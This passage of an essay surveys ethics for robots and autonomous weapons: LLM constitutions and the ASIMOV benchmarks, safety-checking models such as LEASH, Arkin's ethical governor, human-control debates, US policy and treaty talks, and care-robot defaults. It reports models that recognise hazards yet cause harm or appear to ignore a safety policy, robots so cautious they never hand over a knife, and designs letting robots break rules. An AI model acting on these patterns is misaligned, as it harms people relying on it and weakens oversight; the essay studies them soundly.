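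So the results in the normal condition came mostly from the model's own common sense. The rules mattered much more in the reversed condition, where long and specific constitutions performed best. This makes sense because a model can check a rule like "do not exit the fenced area" without any view about what is good. Language models can be manipulated through the text and images they receive, which is partly why the group proposes a separate checking model with a protected prompt.

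Amending the constitutions had mixed effects on their scores. Five rounds raised the average score of one 32-rule constitution from 68.7% to 80.6%, but ten rounds lowered the score of Asimov's laws from 75.1% to 67.7%. Amending also makes constitutions very long. The highest-scoring one has about 298,000 characters, roughly the length of a short novel, so few people would review it properly. The amended science-fiction constitution is 24 times shorter and scores only two points lower.

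Sermanet and colleagues argue that rules are worth writing down even if the model already knows most of them, because small, fast models know less, a shared text gives different models the same standard, and people can change a text. The need to state local rules seems to me an even stronger reason.

A robot cannot work out from common sense which corridor a particular hospital has closed to it. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, similarly points out that Google's tests check a model's behaviour but do not determine what a specific robot may do at a specific site.

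### Newer tests and the Gemini robots

In autumn 2025, Google DeepMind released a second version of the benchmark with its robot model, *Gemini Robotics 1.5*. The new version tests whether models can apply written limits on the robot's own body. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models a picture and a rule such as "I cannot lift objects over 20kg", and told them to point to the objects they could safely handle. A model failed if it pointed to even one forbidden object.

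The failure rates ranged from 38.6% to 75%. The three largest models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, identified the most likely injury in a written scenario 92.3% of the time on average, so general ignorance of danger did not explain the failures. The models had to infer weight, temperature or balance from a picture and then connect it to the rule. They did worst on rules about the shape and type of the gripper.

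Jindal and colleagues trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 examples in which the written reasoning lists every object, marks whether each one satisfies the rule, and only then gives an answer. After training, the model broke the rules less often than any other model they tested, and its reasoning was half as long as before.

Those models are now more than a year old. In July 2026 Google released Gemini Robotics ER 2, which plans a robot's steps and passes them to a separate model that produces the movements. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the planning model follows written safety instructions and detects nearby people better than its predecessor and other leading models. It stopped a humanoid robot when somebody came close and resumed work once the area was clear. A new benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, comes closer to testing how well a model screens actions.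 According to Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, it measures whether the planning model refuses unsafe actions, recognises impossible tasks and asks a person for help when uncertain.

Google is cautious about relying on any of this. Its safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes stopping for people as "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". In the model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), Google DeepMind tells users not to use the model for safety-critical work, including healthcare and transportation, which rules out many care robots and all driverless cars.

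### Knowing that an action is dangerous and doing it anyway

Models that control robots often fail to act on risks they can identify when asked, so a high score on safety questions does not show that a robot will act safely. Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Jump In*, put twelve models in control of a simulated robot arm in 91 household scenes where carrying out the instruction would cause harm. They also asked each model, yes or no, whether the instruction in each scene was risky. Ten of the twelve called more than 87% of the instructions risky, but only two refused in more than 70% of the runs. GPT-6 Luna recognised 95.6% of the risks, but refused in only 12.8% of runs and caused harm in 63.4%.

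In one scene, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat is in the path of the door. GPT-6 Astra called this risky when answering the question. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit the cat while closing the door. More often, the models' written thoughts did not mention the victim or the hazard at all, which happened in about half of the harmful runs. The models did especially badly when told to leave medicine within a baby's reach or beside food, perhaps because the movement itself looks harmless.

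The results show that an ASIMOV score, which measures only answers, can be a poor guide to how a model acts. They do not show that a constitution would fail, because the prompt in this experiment contained no safety rules. When Chang and colleagues added a reminder that the people and animals in the images were living beings, harm fell from 37.4% to 30.4% of runs, which offers some encouragement to people who favour written rules. The models had the relevant knowledge, and the reminder got them to use it somewhat more often.

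A designer can go further and have a model check that each action is safe before the robot takes it. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives a safety policy written in plain language to the planning model and to three checks. One check reviews the task, another reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews steps that may be irreversible, currently opening the gripper and pouring. Each check produces a safety score between 0 and 1 and allows the step only if the score is above a set threshold. If the planner proposes carrying a cup of water over a laptop, the action check blocks it and the planner has to find a way around the laptop.

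Across 92 simulated tasks, Zhu and colleagues' written policy and checks together reduced GPT-6 Astra's rate of harm from 11.2% to zero and GPT-6 Luna's from 61.2% to 12.7%. Gemini 4 Argon's rate fell less, from 9.1% to 5.8%, and in some runs the model appeared to ignore the policy. On a physical arm, four of the five models tested caused no harm in 13 runs each, but a robot that causes harm in 20% of runs would still have about a 5% chance of causing none in 13. The researchers did not test the policy and the checks separately, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

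The physical trials also showed the opposite fault. None of those four models managed to hand a person a small knife or move a cleaver around someone's hand, and in many runs they never started. Such a robot would be safe but not very useful to a carer who needs a knife passed across the kitchen.

### Showing the model past cases

Designers can also give a language model precedents. *Case Repositories* (2023) proposes that experts, members of the public and language models together build a store of decided cases to complement a constitution. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this as alignment by detailed example and connects it to reasoning by analogy in the common law. Supporters of this approach argue, much as the Andersons do, that people can agree on particular cases even when they disagree about a principle or what its words mean.

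In a robot, software could convert a description of the current situation into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers. It would then find the stored cases whose numbers are closest and add them to the prompt, along with the decision made in each case and the reasons for it. When the robot is outside the bedroom door, the prompt might include last month's fall in the bathroom, when the daughter told the robot to go in, and an evening when the thud was only a dropped book.

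Unlike Horty's reason model, this approach needs no list of factors. If a mother refuses television because of an exam, the store keeps her sentence. However, the precedents no longer bind the language model, which may follow the retrieved cases, ignore them or draw a distinction that no parent would accept. There is also no equivalent of Canavotto's check for new contradictions. Retrieval can go wrong too, because nearly identical descriptions, such as "a thud, then silence" and "a thud, then humming", can call for opposite decisions.

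### Breadth against a derivation that people can check

An investigator can trace each decision of Arkin's governor to particular statements and constraints. Sermanet and colleagues tried to make their model's decisions similarly traceable by having it give a reason, suggest a safer instruction and cite the rule it relied on. In a live video test, the model allowed using a knife on a banana but forbade using it on a hand, citing the rule against harming living things. On another occasion it forbade cutting the banana, under a rule about fragile items.

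The citation is useful because anyone can see from it that the model stretched the word "fragile" and can then rewrite the rule. But the same model generated the explanation, which may not reflect what produced the decision, and nobody can check its steps by hand, as they could with a derivation, to confirm that the verdict follows. A rewritten rule may also fail in a new way that only further testing would reveal.

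Zhu and colleagues first tried a general-purpose language model for their checks, but each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more. They switched to faster models that return only a score and add less than 2% to the time a task takes. However, an investigator can learn even less from a score of 0.3 than from a doubtful explanation.

The choice between a language model and logical rules depends on the robot. An armed drone needs fairly few prohibitions, and wrongly permitting an action can kill people, so it is worth giving up breadth for rules whose application people can verify. A household robot faces a wide variety of minor hazards. A logical rule book would omit most of them, so it could be unsafe even if its derivations were correct. A language model is probably the better choice for that robot, with simple hard limits on speed and force that the model cannot override.

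A robot can also combine the two approaches. It could use a language model to recognize that the child has done her homework and that bedtime is near, then use Horty's model to determine what the parents' precedents require. If the robot got the answer wrong, the parents could see whether it had misread a fact or followed a bad precedent. But the robot would again overlook anything missing from the list of factors, including the exam.

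## Keeping the decision to use force with people

The governor, the learned principles, the binding precedents and the written constitutions all leave the final decision to the robot, on the assumption that somebody can constrain it well enough. Opponents of autonomous weapons object to this when the decision is whether to use force against people. Some think the constraints could never be good enough, and others think a person should decide even if they were.

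"A person decides" can mean several things. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield who helped found the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, lists five levels of human control in *Staying in the Loop* (2016):

1. A person deliberates about a particular target before starting an attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it.
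4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without any human involvement.

Sharkey would allow software to suggest a list of targets, provided that people have the time and information to think about each one. He rejects having people merely approve the software's choice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation without looking for evidence against it. Arkin's armed drone would operate at the fifth level, although an operator could override it.

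### Whether lawful attacks need human understanding

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep harm to civilians proportionate to the military advantage. In *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012), Sharkey argued that robots could not follow either rule.

Sensors could detect people but not reliably identify which were fighters. Programmers also had no definition of "civilian" they could write into software, because the main treaty defines civilians as people who are not fighters, and civilians lose their protection while taking a direct part in the fighting. Soldiers can use common sense and an understanding of what other people are trying to do, both of which Sharkey said robots lacked.

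Suppose a drone's camera shows a man digging beside a road at two in the morning. He may be burying a bomb, or he may be a farmer clearing a ditch for his turn to use the irrigation water. A soldier who has spent months in the valley may know that farmers take turns irrigating, even at night. A rule that allowed attacks on anyone digging beside a road at night would lead the drone to kill the farmer, and the rule's author probably wouldn't have thought of an exception for irrigation.

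Sharkey divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is finding the way of attacking that does the least harm to civilians, and software can help with that. The hard problem is deciding whether the attack is worth the remaining harm. There is no unit for comparing five civilian lives with a radar station, so a commander has to make a judgement and be able to defend it.

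Arkin's governor handles the easy problem with its search, but for the hard one it relies on a table and a rating of the target's importance, both supplied by people before the mission. Better numbers would not entirely fix this, because a target's importance changes during a battle. A bridge may matter a great deal while enemy tanks are approaching it but very little once they have crossed. If a commander keeps updating the rating, a person is still making much of the judgement.

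The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war and helps victims of war, is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will hit, or when or where. Its *Position on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2021) explains that this is because the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a general description, called a target profile. This uncertainty makes harm to civilians hard to predict, especially if the weapon is active for a long time or covers a large area. The ICRC would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently predict, and would limit how long, where and against what other autonomous weapons may operate.

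These are mostly claims about what machines and their users can do, so better technology could weaken them. Some of what Sharkey wrote in 2012 is already out of date. A current vision-language model could suggest several reasons why a man might be digging at night, though it might still be unable to tell which was true. Models also often fail to act on what they recognise, as Chang and colleagues found with household hazards.

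In early 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, refused on grounds of reliability to let the Pentagon use the company's models in fully autonomous weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* quotes him as saying that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading models are not reliable enough for them. Someone who objects only on these grounds should accept autonomous weapons if the models become reliable enough.

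### Whether being killed by a machine's decision violates dignity

Suppose a robot that never mistakes a civilian for a fighter finds a nineteen-year-old enemy conscript asleep in a cellar and kills him. The laws of war generally allow this, but many people would find it worse than if a soldier had done it. The ICRC's *Ethics and Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018) explains why by arguing that it matters how people are killed, including how the decision was made. If no person decided to kill the conscript, the killing fails to respect his human dignity. A soldier might also have taken him prisoner out of pity, though the law did not require it.

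This argument applies to enemy fighters as well as civilians, and it would still apply however accurate robots became. Artillery raises another difficulty for it. A crew firing at a map reference doesn't consider the individual people there, yet most governments don't regard artillery as an affront to dignity. A defender can reply that the crew still decides to fire at that place and time, knowing that people may die. But then dignity does not require anyone to think about each victim, and it is less clear why a commander who sends out a robot, knowing that people may die, has not done enough.

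Human decisions can also fall short of this ideal. Arkin cites writers on military psychology who found that people killing from a long distance can pretend they are not killing human beings. A soldier who kills out of hatred hardly respects the victim's dignity either.

This view is hardest to defend if robots would kill fewer civilians than human soldiers would. Someone who still opposes the robots has to accept additional deaths to keep the decision to use force with people. That is a lot to accept, but governments have not always chosen weapons by the amount of harm they do. They have banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, even though blinding a soldier is arguably less harmful than killing him.

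The dignity argument applies only when the target is a person. The ICRC therefore wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people, but only regulate those that target objects such as incoming missiles. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) makes a similar distinction in its review process. It exempts some weapons from the highest level of review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles by attacking objects under an operator's supervision.

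### Whether anyone can delegate the authority to kill

People have a right to life, which the law lets others override only under certain conditions. In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), Peter Asaro, a philosopher at The New School, argues that the laws of war implicitly require a human being to determine whether those conditions are met. He concludes that soldiers and governments have a duty not to let a machine start using lethal force unless a person has judged that it is legitimate in that particular case.

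He draws on due process. Software that perfectly predicted a criminal court's verdicts would still not give a defendant a trial, because a trial requires people with the authority to judge, who hear the evidence and take responsibility for the verdict. Similarly, a robot that always attacked the right people would get the correct result without the authority to act on it.

Armies delegate the authority to kill all the time, but they delegate it to soldiers, who are themselves bound by the law and can refuse an unlawful order. The ICRC similarly holds that the legal duties apply to the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that they cannot transfer those duties to a weapon.

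US policy allows the human decision to come earlier. It requires a person to assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which may then operate by itself (Congressional Research Service, 2026). Asaro and the US government both require a human decision, but they disagree about how specific it has to be. Asaro would accept "destroy that convoy" from someone who had judged the attack on it, but not "destroy any tank in these ten square kilometres before dark", which is closer to the orders in Arkin's demonstrations.

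The treaties don't settle this disagreement. Their drafters assumed that people would decide whom to attack because nothing else could, but that doesn't by itself show that they prohibited any alternative. A new treaty could make Asaro's duty explicit. A related but separate worry is that nobody could be held responsible for an unlawful killing. A government could address that by making commanders liable for everything a robot does, but this wouldn't show that the robot had any right to decide.

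### Arkin's comparison with soldiers

Arkin argues in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* that robots only need to behave better than soldiers do, not perfectly, and that this would save civilian lives.

He gives six reasons for thinking they eventually could. A robot does not have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when unsure about a target. It could have better sensors than a person and combine information from many sources faster. Designers can leave out the fear and anger that lead to crimes. A robot working alongside soldiers could also report their abuses, and its presence might discourage some of them.

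The remaining reason concerns "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore or distort information that does not fit what they already believe. Arkin's example is the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people. Crew members reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, although the ship's equipment had correctly recorded it climbing.

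For evidence about soldiers, Arkin uses a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on American troops in Iraq. These are some of its findings:

| | Soldiers | Marines |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed that noncombatants should be treated with dignity and respect | 47% | 38% |
| Agreed that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents | 17% | 17% |
| Did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent noncombatant | 45% | 60% |
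| Had faced ethical situations in which they did not know how to respond | 28% | 31% |

About 10% of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to have done so, and those who had lost a team member committed more violations. The findings on anger and loss support Arkin most directly, because they link the abuses to emotions a robot would not have. Ethics training did not solve the problem, since many of the troops who didn't know how to respond had received it.

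### How far the soldiers' record supports robots

The survey measured something narrower than Arkin's conclusion requires. It defined "mistreatment" as hitting or kicking a noncombatant, or damaging property, when it was not necessary. It did not estimate how often troops killed civilians unlawfully, and some respondents may have hidden what they had done. Arkin's group never measured how often the governor made mistakes, so there is no comparable figure for robots.

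The troops were also fighting insurgents who lived among civilians, a kind of war in which Arkin would not use his robots. It would be more useful to know how soldiers behave in the narrow situations he has in mind.

Removing anger would leave other causes of war crimes, which Arkin says include unclear orders, weak leadership and pressure to produce a high body count. A robot would not resent the people it was fighting, but if a commander wanted a higher body count and rated every target as highly important, the governor's table would permit more civilian deaths. Some human soldiers would refuse to take part. However, the robot would keep a record of the ratings, and no single officer could remove the laws of war from its memory.

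Arkin also cites a claim by S. L. A. Marshall, a US Army historian, that only 15% of the men he interviewed after Second World War battles had fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted the figure, but if it is even roughly right, human reluctance to kill has spared many people. A robot would not have that reluctance unless somebody designed it in.

Most of Arkin's six reasons don't require the robot to make the final decision. A remotely controlled drone doesn't need to protect itself either, better sensors can inform a human operator, and an unarmed robot can report abuses. An army could also have the governor check a person's decisions. Suppose the operator and the governor each approve one in ten unlawful attacks. If their mistakes were unrelated, only one unlawful attack in a hundred would get past both. The real figure would probably be higher, because both might misjudge the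 same difficult cases, and an operator who knew that the governor was checking might become careless. Requiring both to approve would also block more lawful attacks. Even so, this arrangement seems to protect civilians better than replacing the operator, at least when there is time to use it.

A person may not have time to decide whether to use force if a missile is seconds away, and an enemy may jam the radio link to a drone. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) mentions operating without reliable communications as an expected benefit of lethal autonomous weapons. This is a serious reason for wanting them, but it is mainly about winning battles. In some circumstances a robot can fight only if it decides alone, but whether it should fight in those circumstances is still an open question.

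### Orders that commanders and machines can both read

Researchers at the US Naval Postgraduate School and the defence company Raytheon take a middle position in which software checks a robot's orders and constraints in advance, while a commander remains responsible for what the robot does. Their paper *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) sets four requirements. People must be able to predict the robot's behaviour, qualified people must have ultimate control over the results, every failure must be traceable to a particular person or organisation, and anyone held liable must have been able to foresee the outcome.

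The robot's software has the usual three layers, which the group models on a ship's crew. Most of the ethical constraints apply in the top layer, which directs the mission as a captain would.

A mission is a chart of goals, and each goal has up to three exits: one for success, one for a failure from which the robot cannot recover, and one for a constraint that the robot is about to break. Suppose an unmanned boat has orders to find and attack an enemy vessel, with a constraint against endangering civilian boats. If a fishing boat drifts close to the target, the constraint exit can send the unmanned boat back to watching, or to a step in which it must consult its commander. The mission should not simply follow its plan for engine trouble, because the attack has not failed in the ordinary sense.

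The commander can read this chart as a diagram, and software can translate the same mission into several programming languages. It can also translate the mission into a formal description that lets a program prove certain things about it:

- The chosen vehicles are capable of achieving their goals.
- There is no way of carrying out the mission in which a vehicle breaks a constraint.
- At least one way of carrying it out might succeed.

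The last check is useful because an order that the boat can never carry out would satisfy every prohibition.

These proofs depend on the large assumption that a vehicle can recognise when it is about to break a constraint. The model doesn't describe how. If the boat's cameras miss the fishing boat, the attack goes ahead, and the proof is still formally correct. Brutzman and colleagues state this assumption openly. They also assume that whoever planned the mission has already resolved any conflicts between ethical priorities, so the hard part of proportionality stays with people.

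The formal language causes its own problems. It treats anything missing from a description as unknown instead of absent. Suppose a rule requires every mission to have a constraint, and an officer forgets to include one. The program may infer that an unnamed constraint exists and fail to report the mistake. It may also conclude that two items with different names are the same thing. The group was exploring a different checking language to avoid these errors.

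Whether this approach satisfies opponents of autonomous weapons depends on the orders. If every attack requires a commander's approval, and the commander has time to consider it, the system meets Asaro's demand. If the orders don't require that approval, the boat is an autonomous weapon, even though its instructions have been carefully checked. The paper draws on sea trials of two autonomous underwater vehicles, but reports no trial involving a decision to use force and no test of how well commanders understand the charts.

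In 2024 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began a programme called ASIMOV, which is separate from Google's benchmark of the same name. The programme aims to develop ways of measuring how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready an autonomous system is to operate in it. Measuring the difficulty matters because a robot that makes no errors in an empty desert may still be dangerous in a town. Such scores could supply the data that Arkin's comparison lacks, if DARPA published them and soldiers faced the same situations.

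### What US policy allows

US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) complained that the revision left this phrase ambiguous. The ambiguity is useful to the Pentagon because the phrase could cover both an operator who approves each target and a commander who launches a weapon to hunt for several hours. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, described the phrase as a centrepiece of the US position in the United Nations talks.

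The 2023 directive is more definite about procedure. Unless an exemption applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before anyone fields it. The weapon must finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or request further input from an operator. These constraints are simpler than the governor's and much easier to check.

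Outsiders cannot easily tell how much the review matters. Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had been required to go through it as of 2019, and that the deputy defence secretary can waive most of it for urgent military need. The Pentagon also avoided questions about the reviews after the 2023 revision, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

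On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered a new version. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon until 3 September to issue it and required a review every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it. The memorandum calls for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, but also says that commanders remain accountable and that AI systems must be reliable and controllable.

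A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that a hasty rewrite risked attacks on civilians and friendly troops (Gallego, 2026). He added that an enemy might trick a poorly tested weapon into such an attack so that an ally would close its bases to American forces. Even someone interested only in military power should take this argument for safeguards seriously.

Congress has considered defining human judgement more closely. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes a draft defence bill that a Senate committee finished in June. It would require human supervision, a way to intervene or stop the weapon, and records of the data and logic used to select targets. It would also ban using AI to decide on a nuclear launch. The bill gives the Pentagon's independent testing office an important role, although the Pentagon's budget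 request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. The House version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these machines. In September 2026, Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the target date in a memo of 30 November for the command to start operating is 1 October 2027. Congress must authorise the command, though according to the memo Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act. The mission statement Vincent quotes is about building cheap unmanned weapons quickly and in large numbers.

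After almost two decades, no fielded weapon is publicly known to use an ethical governor like Arkin's. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any leading AI model inside an autonomous weapon either. Secrecy limits what can be concluded from this.

Software can shape an attack without being part of the weapon that carries it out. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software that combines sensor data and chooses targets should itself count as a weapon system. A definition limited to the drone would miss cases where software has made most of the decision and a person only presses a button.

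### The Geneva negotiations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for 13 years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which generally decides by consensus, so one country can block an agreement. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, describes the main proposal before the November 2026 conference. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador, suggested that countries start negotiating a treaty, with 15 days of talks in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028. Support for international controls seemed broad, and 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution on the subject in October.

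The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed one, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that the 128 countries involved will keep talking until 2028.

Any text that these talks produce could be useful even if it is not binding. A text requiring a person to judge each attack on people would give Asaro's duty wide recognition and make violations easier to criticise. But almost any current practice could comply with a text that repeated the American phrase about appropriate human judgement. The wording, which is not yet settled, therefore matters at least as much as whether the text is binding.

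### What evidence could settle

A large trial could settle much of the dispute about human understanding. Researchers could give the same simulated situations to soldiers, to soldiers advised by a governor, and to robots deciding alone. Some situations should include jammed communications, faulty sensors and disguised enemies. The researchers would count how often each group attacked people who should have been safe and how often it failed to make a lawful attack. The advised soldiers are essential because, without them, a good result for the robots might only show that soldiers need better information.

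Proportionality would be harder to score because experienced commanders often disagree about it. The researchers could at least check whether the robot's decisions fell within the range of the commanders' and whether they changed sensibly when a target became less important. If robots did clearly better than advised soldiers across many realistic situations, Sharkey's practical objections would be much weaker in those situations. If they did worse, Arkin's case would fail for now, although he could still hope for better machines.

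Neither result would show whether a person must judge each killing. Asaro could accept that the robot made fewer mistakes and still deny that it had the authority to decide. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths could reject that principle if following it meant that more people died. The trial also could not determine how many additional deaths, if any, would be acceptable to keep the decision with people.

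Armies could still test whether human control provides what its defenders value by recording how long operators spend on each target, what they look at and how often they refuse approval. If operators approved nearly everything within a few seconds, their presence would do little for the dignity of the people they killed, and defenders of human control would also have to demand more time for each decision.

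## What a robot should do when no rule or case fits

People who write constraints for a robot in advance won't foresee every situation in which it will apply them. Sometimes no rule or precedent will cover the situation. Probably more often, a rule will apply but lead to a decision that its writers would have rejected.

Software can detect when no stored rule or precedent settles a decision. Horty's reason model, for example, identifies the decisions that precedents leave open. But software gets no such warning when a rule applies and suits the situation badly. In *Implementing Pro-social Rule Bending in an Elder-care Robot Environment*, the rule-following robot was clearly instructed to stay out of the bathroom, and it obeyed even when the resident never came out.

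Designers can try to foresee more exceptions, but they also need a default for the situations they miss. The robot could stop, ask a person, follow the most similar past case, or break the rule for a good reason.

### Adding exceptions in advance

Townsend and colleagues developed their rule-writing procedure at the University of York. It covers social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms, so researchers call the results SLEEC rules. The procedure has five stages:

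1. List the principles that matter for this robot, such as privacy, autonomy and avoiding harm.
2. Find something concrete to stand in for each principle, such as consent for autonomy. Link it to what the robot can sense and do, and write a simple rule.
3. Ask users, carers, lawyers and others what could go wrong if the robot followed the rule.
4. If two principles conflict, decide which matters more in this setting.
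5. Add an "unless" clause, then go back to stage 3 with the new version.

The rule about opening the curtains on request shows how the clauses build up. Under the first exception, the robot leaves the curtains closed if the user is undressed, and explains why. This refusal might upset the user badly, so the group adds a second exception under which the robot opens the curtains if the user is highly distressed.

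The final version is still flawed because the clause does not mention the cause of the distress. Townsend and colleagues were thinking of someone upset by the robot's refusal, but a confused user who is undressed and in pain might also ask for the curtains to be opened. The robot would then expose her to the street without relieving the pain. A third exception could fix this, but only if somebody thought of it and the robot could tell one kind of distress from another.

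The best argument for having people decide in advance is that they can take weeks over a decision that a robot may have to carry out in seconds. Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025), in *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, apply this approach to a care robot whose user refuses medicine. People decide how to balance the user's autonomy against harm, given how urgently the user needs the medicine, and the robot only carries out their decision. The researchers ask these people to imagine that they don't know what position they will hold in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. A care-home manager would then have to consider the rule from a patient's side too.

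Software can check the finished rules for some mistakes. *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that does this for an assistive robot called ALMI. The program finds pairs of rules that no robot could always obey together, and pairs in which obeying one rule always means obeying the other. It compares only the rules people have written, so it cannot identify missing exceptions.

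A robot may not detect that no rule or case fits its situation. *Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) explains that a SLEEC rule specifies a response to a particular condition and doesn't set the robot's overall goals. If nobody listed the condition, the robot continues with its task.

### Stopping and its costs

Whether a robot should stop when no rule or case fits depends on its job. Stopping is an attractive default because a stationary machine rarely hits anybody, and engineers know how to make a machine stop. It suits an armed drone like Arkin's, but a care robot that waits outside a bathroom can let someone who has collapsed inside die, and a car that stops in a freeway lane can cause a crash behind it.

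In *Reasoning and Planning with Dynamically Changing Norms*, Olson, Salas-Damian and Forbus (2026) distinguish two assumptions a machine can make about acts nobody has mentioned. It can assume that such acts are forbidden, which the paper recommends for sensitive acts such as sharing personal information, or that they are permitted, which it recommends for simple acts such as walking or sitting. This is sensible, but some of a robot's actions belong to both groups, such as walking into somebody's bedroom, which is a simple movement and also an intrusion.

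Neither assumption makes a robot help anyone. In Olson and colleagues' system, even explicit obligations don't do this. If a user tells the system that it must share her health conditions with her children, it is then allowed to do so when the subject comes up, but it does not tell them on its own initiative.

Whether to wait depends on how the possible harms compare. Let p be the probability that a person needs help, H the harm of leaving that person without it, and I the harm of intruding when nothing is wrong. If the designer is willing to compare harms on one scale, going in is better on average when:

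p × H > (1 − p) × I

If leaving an injured resident alone is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary intrusion, the robot should go in once the chance of an injury exceeds about 1%. Someone who values privacy more would set a higher threshold, but almost nobody would set it so high that the robot waited forever.

### Asking a person

A robot that asks for help hands the decision to someone who may understand the situation better. This works only if the robot recognises that it needs help and the person answers in time. A remote operator might take ten seconds to look at a car's camera images and reply, and at 65 miles an hour the car travels about 290 metres in that time. A care robot can usually wait longer, though perhaps not if someone has fallen.

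Asking can also harm the person it is meant to protect. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024), in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants*, simulated a robot that reminds a resident to take medicine. She acknowledges the reminder but doesn't take the dose. The robot can remind her again, record the missed dose for a care worker to read later, or alert the care worker immediately. They score an immediate alert as just as bad for her autonomy as disobeying her. That seems fair, since an adult who skips a painkiller may not want anyone called about it.

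The answer may also conflict with earlier instructions. Olson and colleagues deal with this by comparing the order and the scope of what a user has said. Their examples concern a woman called Karli and her medical records:

- A later permission makes an exception to a broader prohibition. If Karli says "Do not share my medical records" and then allows her husband to know her prescriptions, the machine may tell him about those and nothing else.
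- A later prohibition cancels any earlier permission that falls entirely within it. If Karli first says that her children must know about her health conditions, and later forbids sharing her medical records, the children lose their access.
- If a prohibition covers only part of what a permission allows, the prohibition wins for that part, whichever came first.

The researchers proved that these rules never make the same act both permitted and forbidden. They also tested the rules in SocialBot, which is a chat program, not a robot, and learns what people like and whom it may tell. It answered correctly in all 1,536 test dialogues. The researchers had generated the dialogues to cover every type of conflict in their logic, so the result is good evidence that the program applies the logic correctly, but weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

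The rule about later prohibitions worries me on behalf of care-home residents, who do not always speak with earlier exceptions in mind.

A resident might tell a robot that it may enter her room if she falls, and a month later snap at it to stay out. If the later instruction overrides the earlier one, she would lose that protection without realising it. The robot could avoid this by asking whether she wants it to stay out even if she falls.

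The system also follows only one person's norms at a time, but a robot in a public place may face competing requests. *A Self-Negotiation Framework for Ethical Decision-Making during Task Interruptions in Service Robots* (Reichert, Memon and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping mall robot that is guiding Alice, who has a small child and urgently needs a bathroom, when Bob, who is elderly, asks for the pharmacy. Both have filled in profiles ranking who should get priority. Bob's profile gives 5 points to people with small children and 4 to elderly people, so by his own standards the robot should continue with Alice.

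If the profiles produce no agreement, the robot falls back on a built-in rule such as first come, first served. An arbitrary rule is good enough when the loser only has to wait a few minutes, but it would be a bad way to choose between two medical emergencies.

### Using similar cases to justify breaking a rule

Ramanayake and Nallur's governor combines the two remaining defaults by using past cases to decide when to break a rule. They took the idea from management research on pro-social rule breaking, in which employees deliberately break a rule to help somebody.

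For each action the robot's controller proposes, the governor consults the written rules and the nearest stored cases, and scores the action's effects on values such as autonomy and well-being. The robot's value settings, which Ramanayake and Nallur call its "character", determine how much loss of each value it will accept. The governor allows the robot to break a rule only if the stored opinions and the value settings both support doing so.

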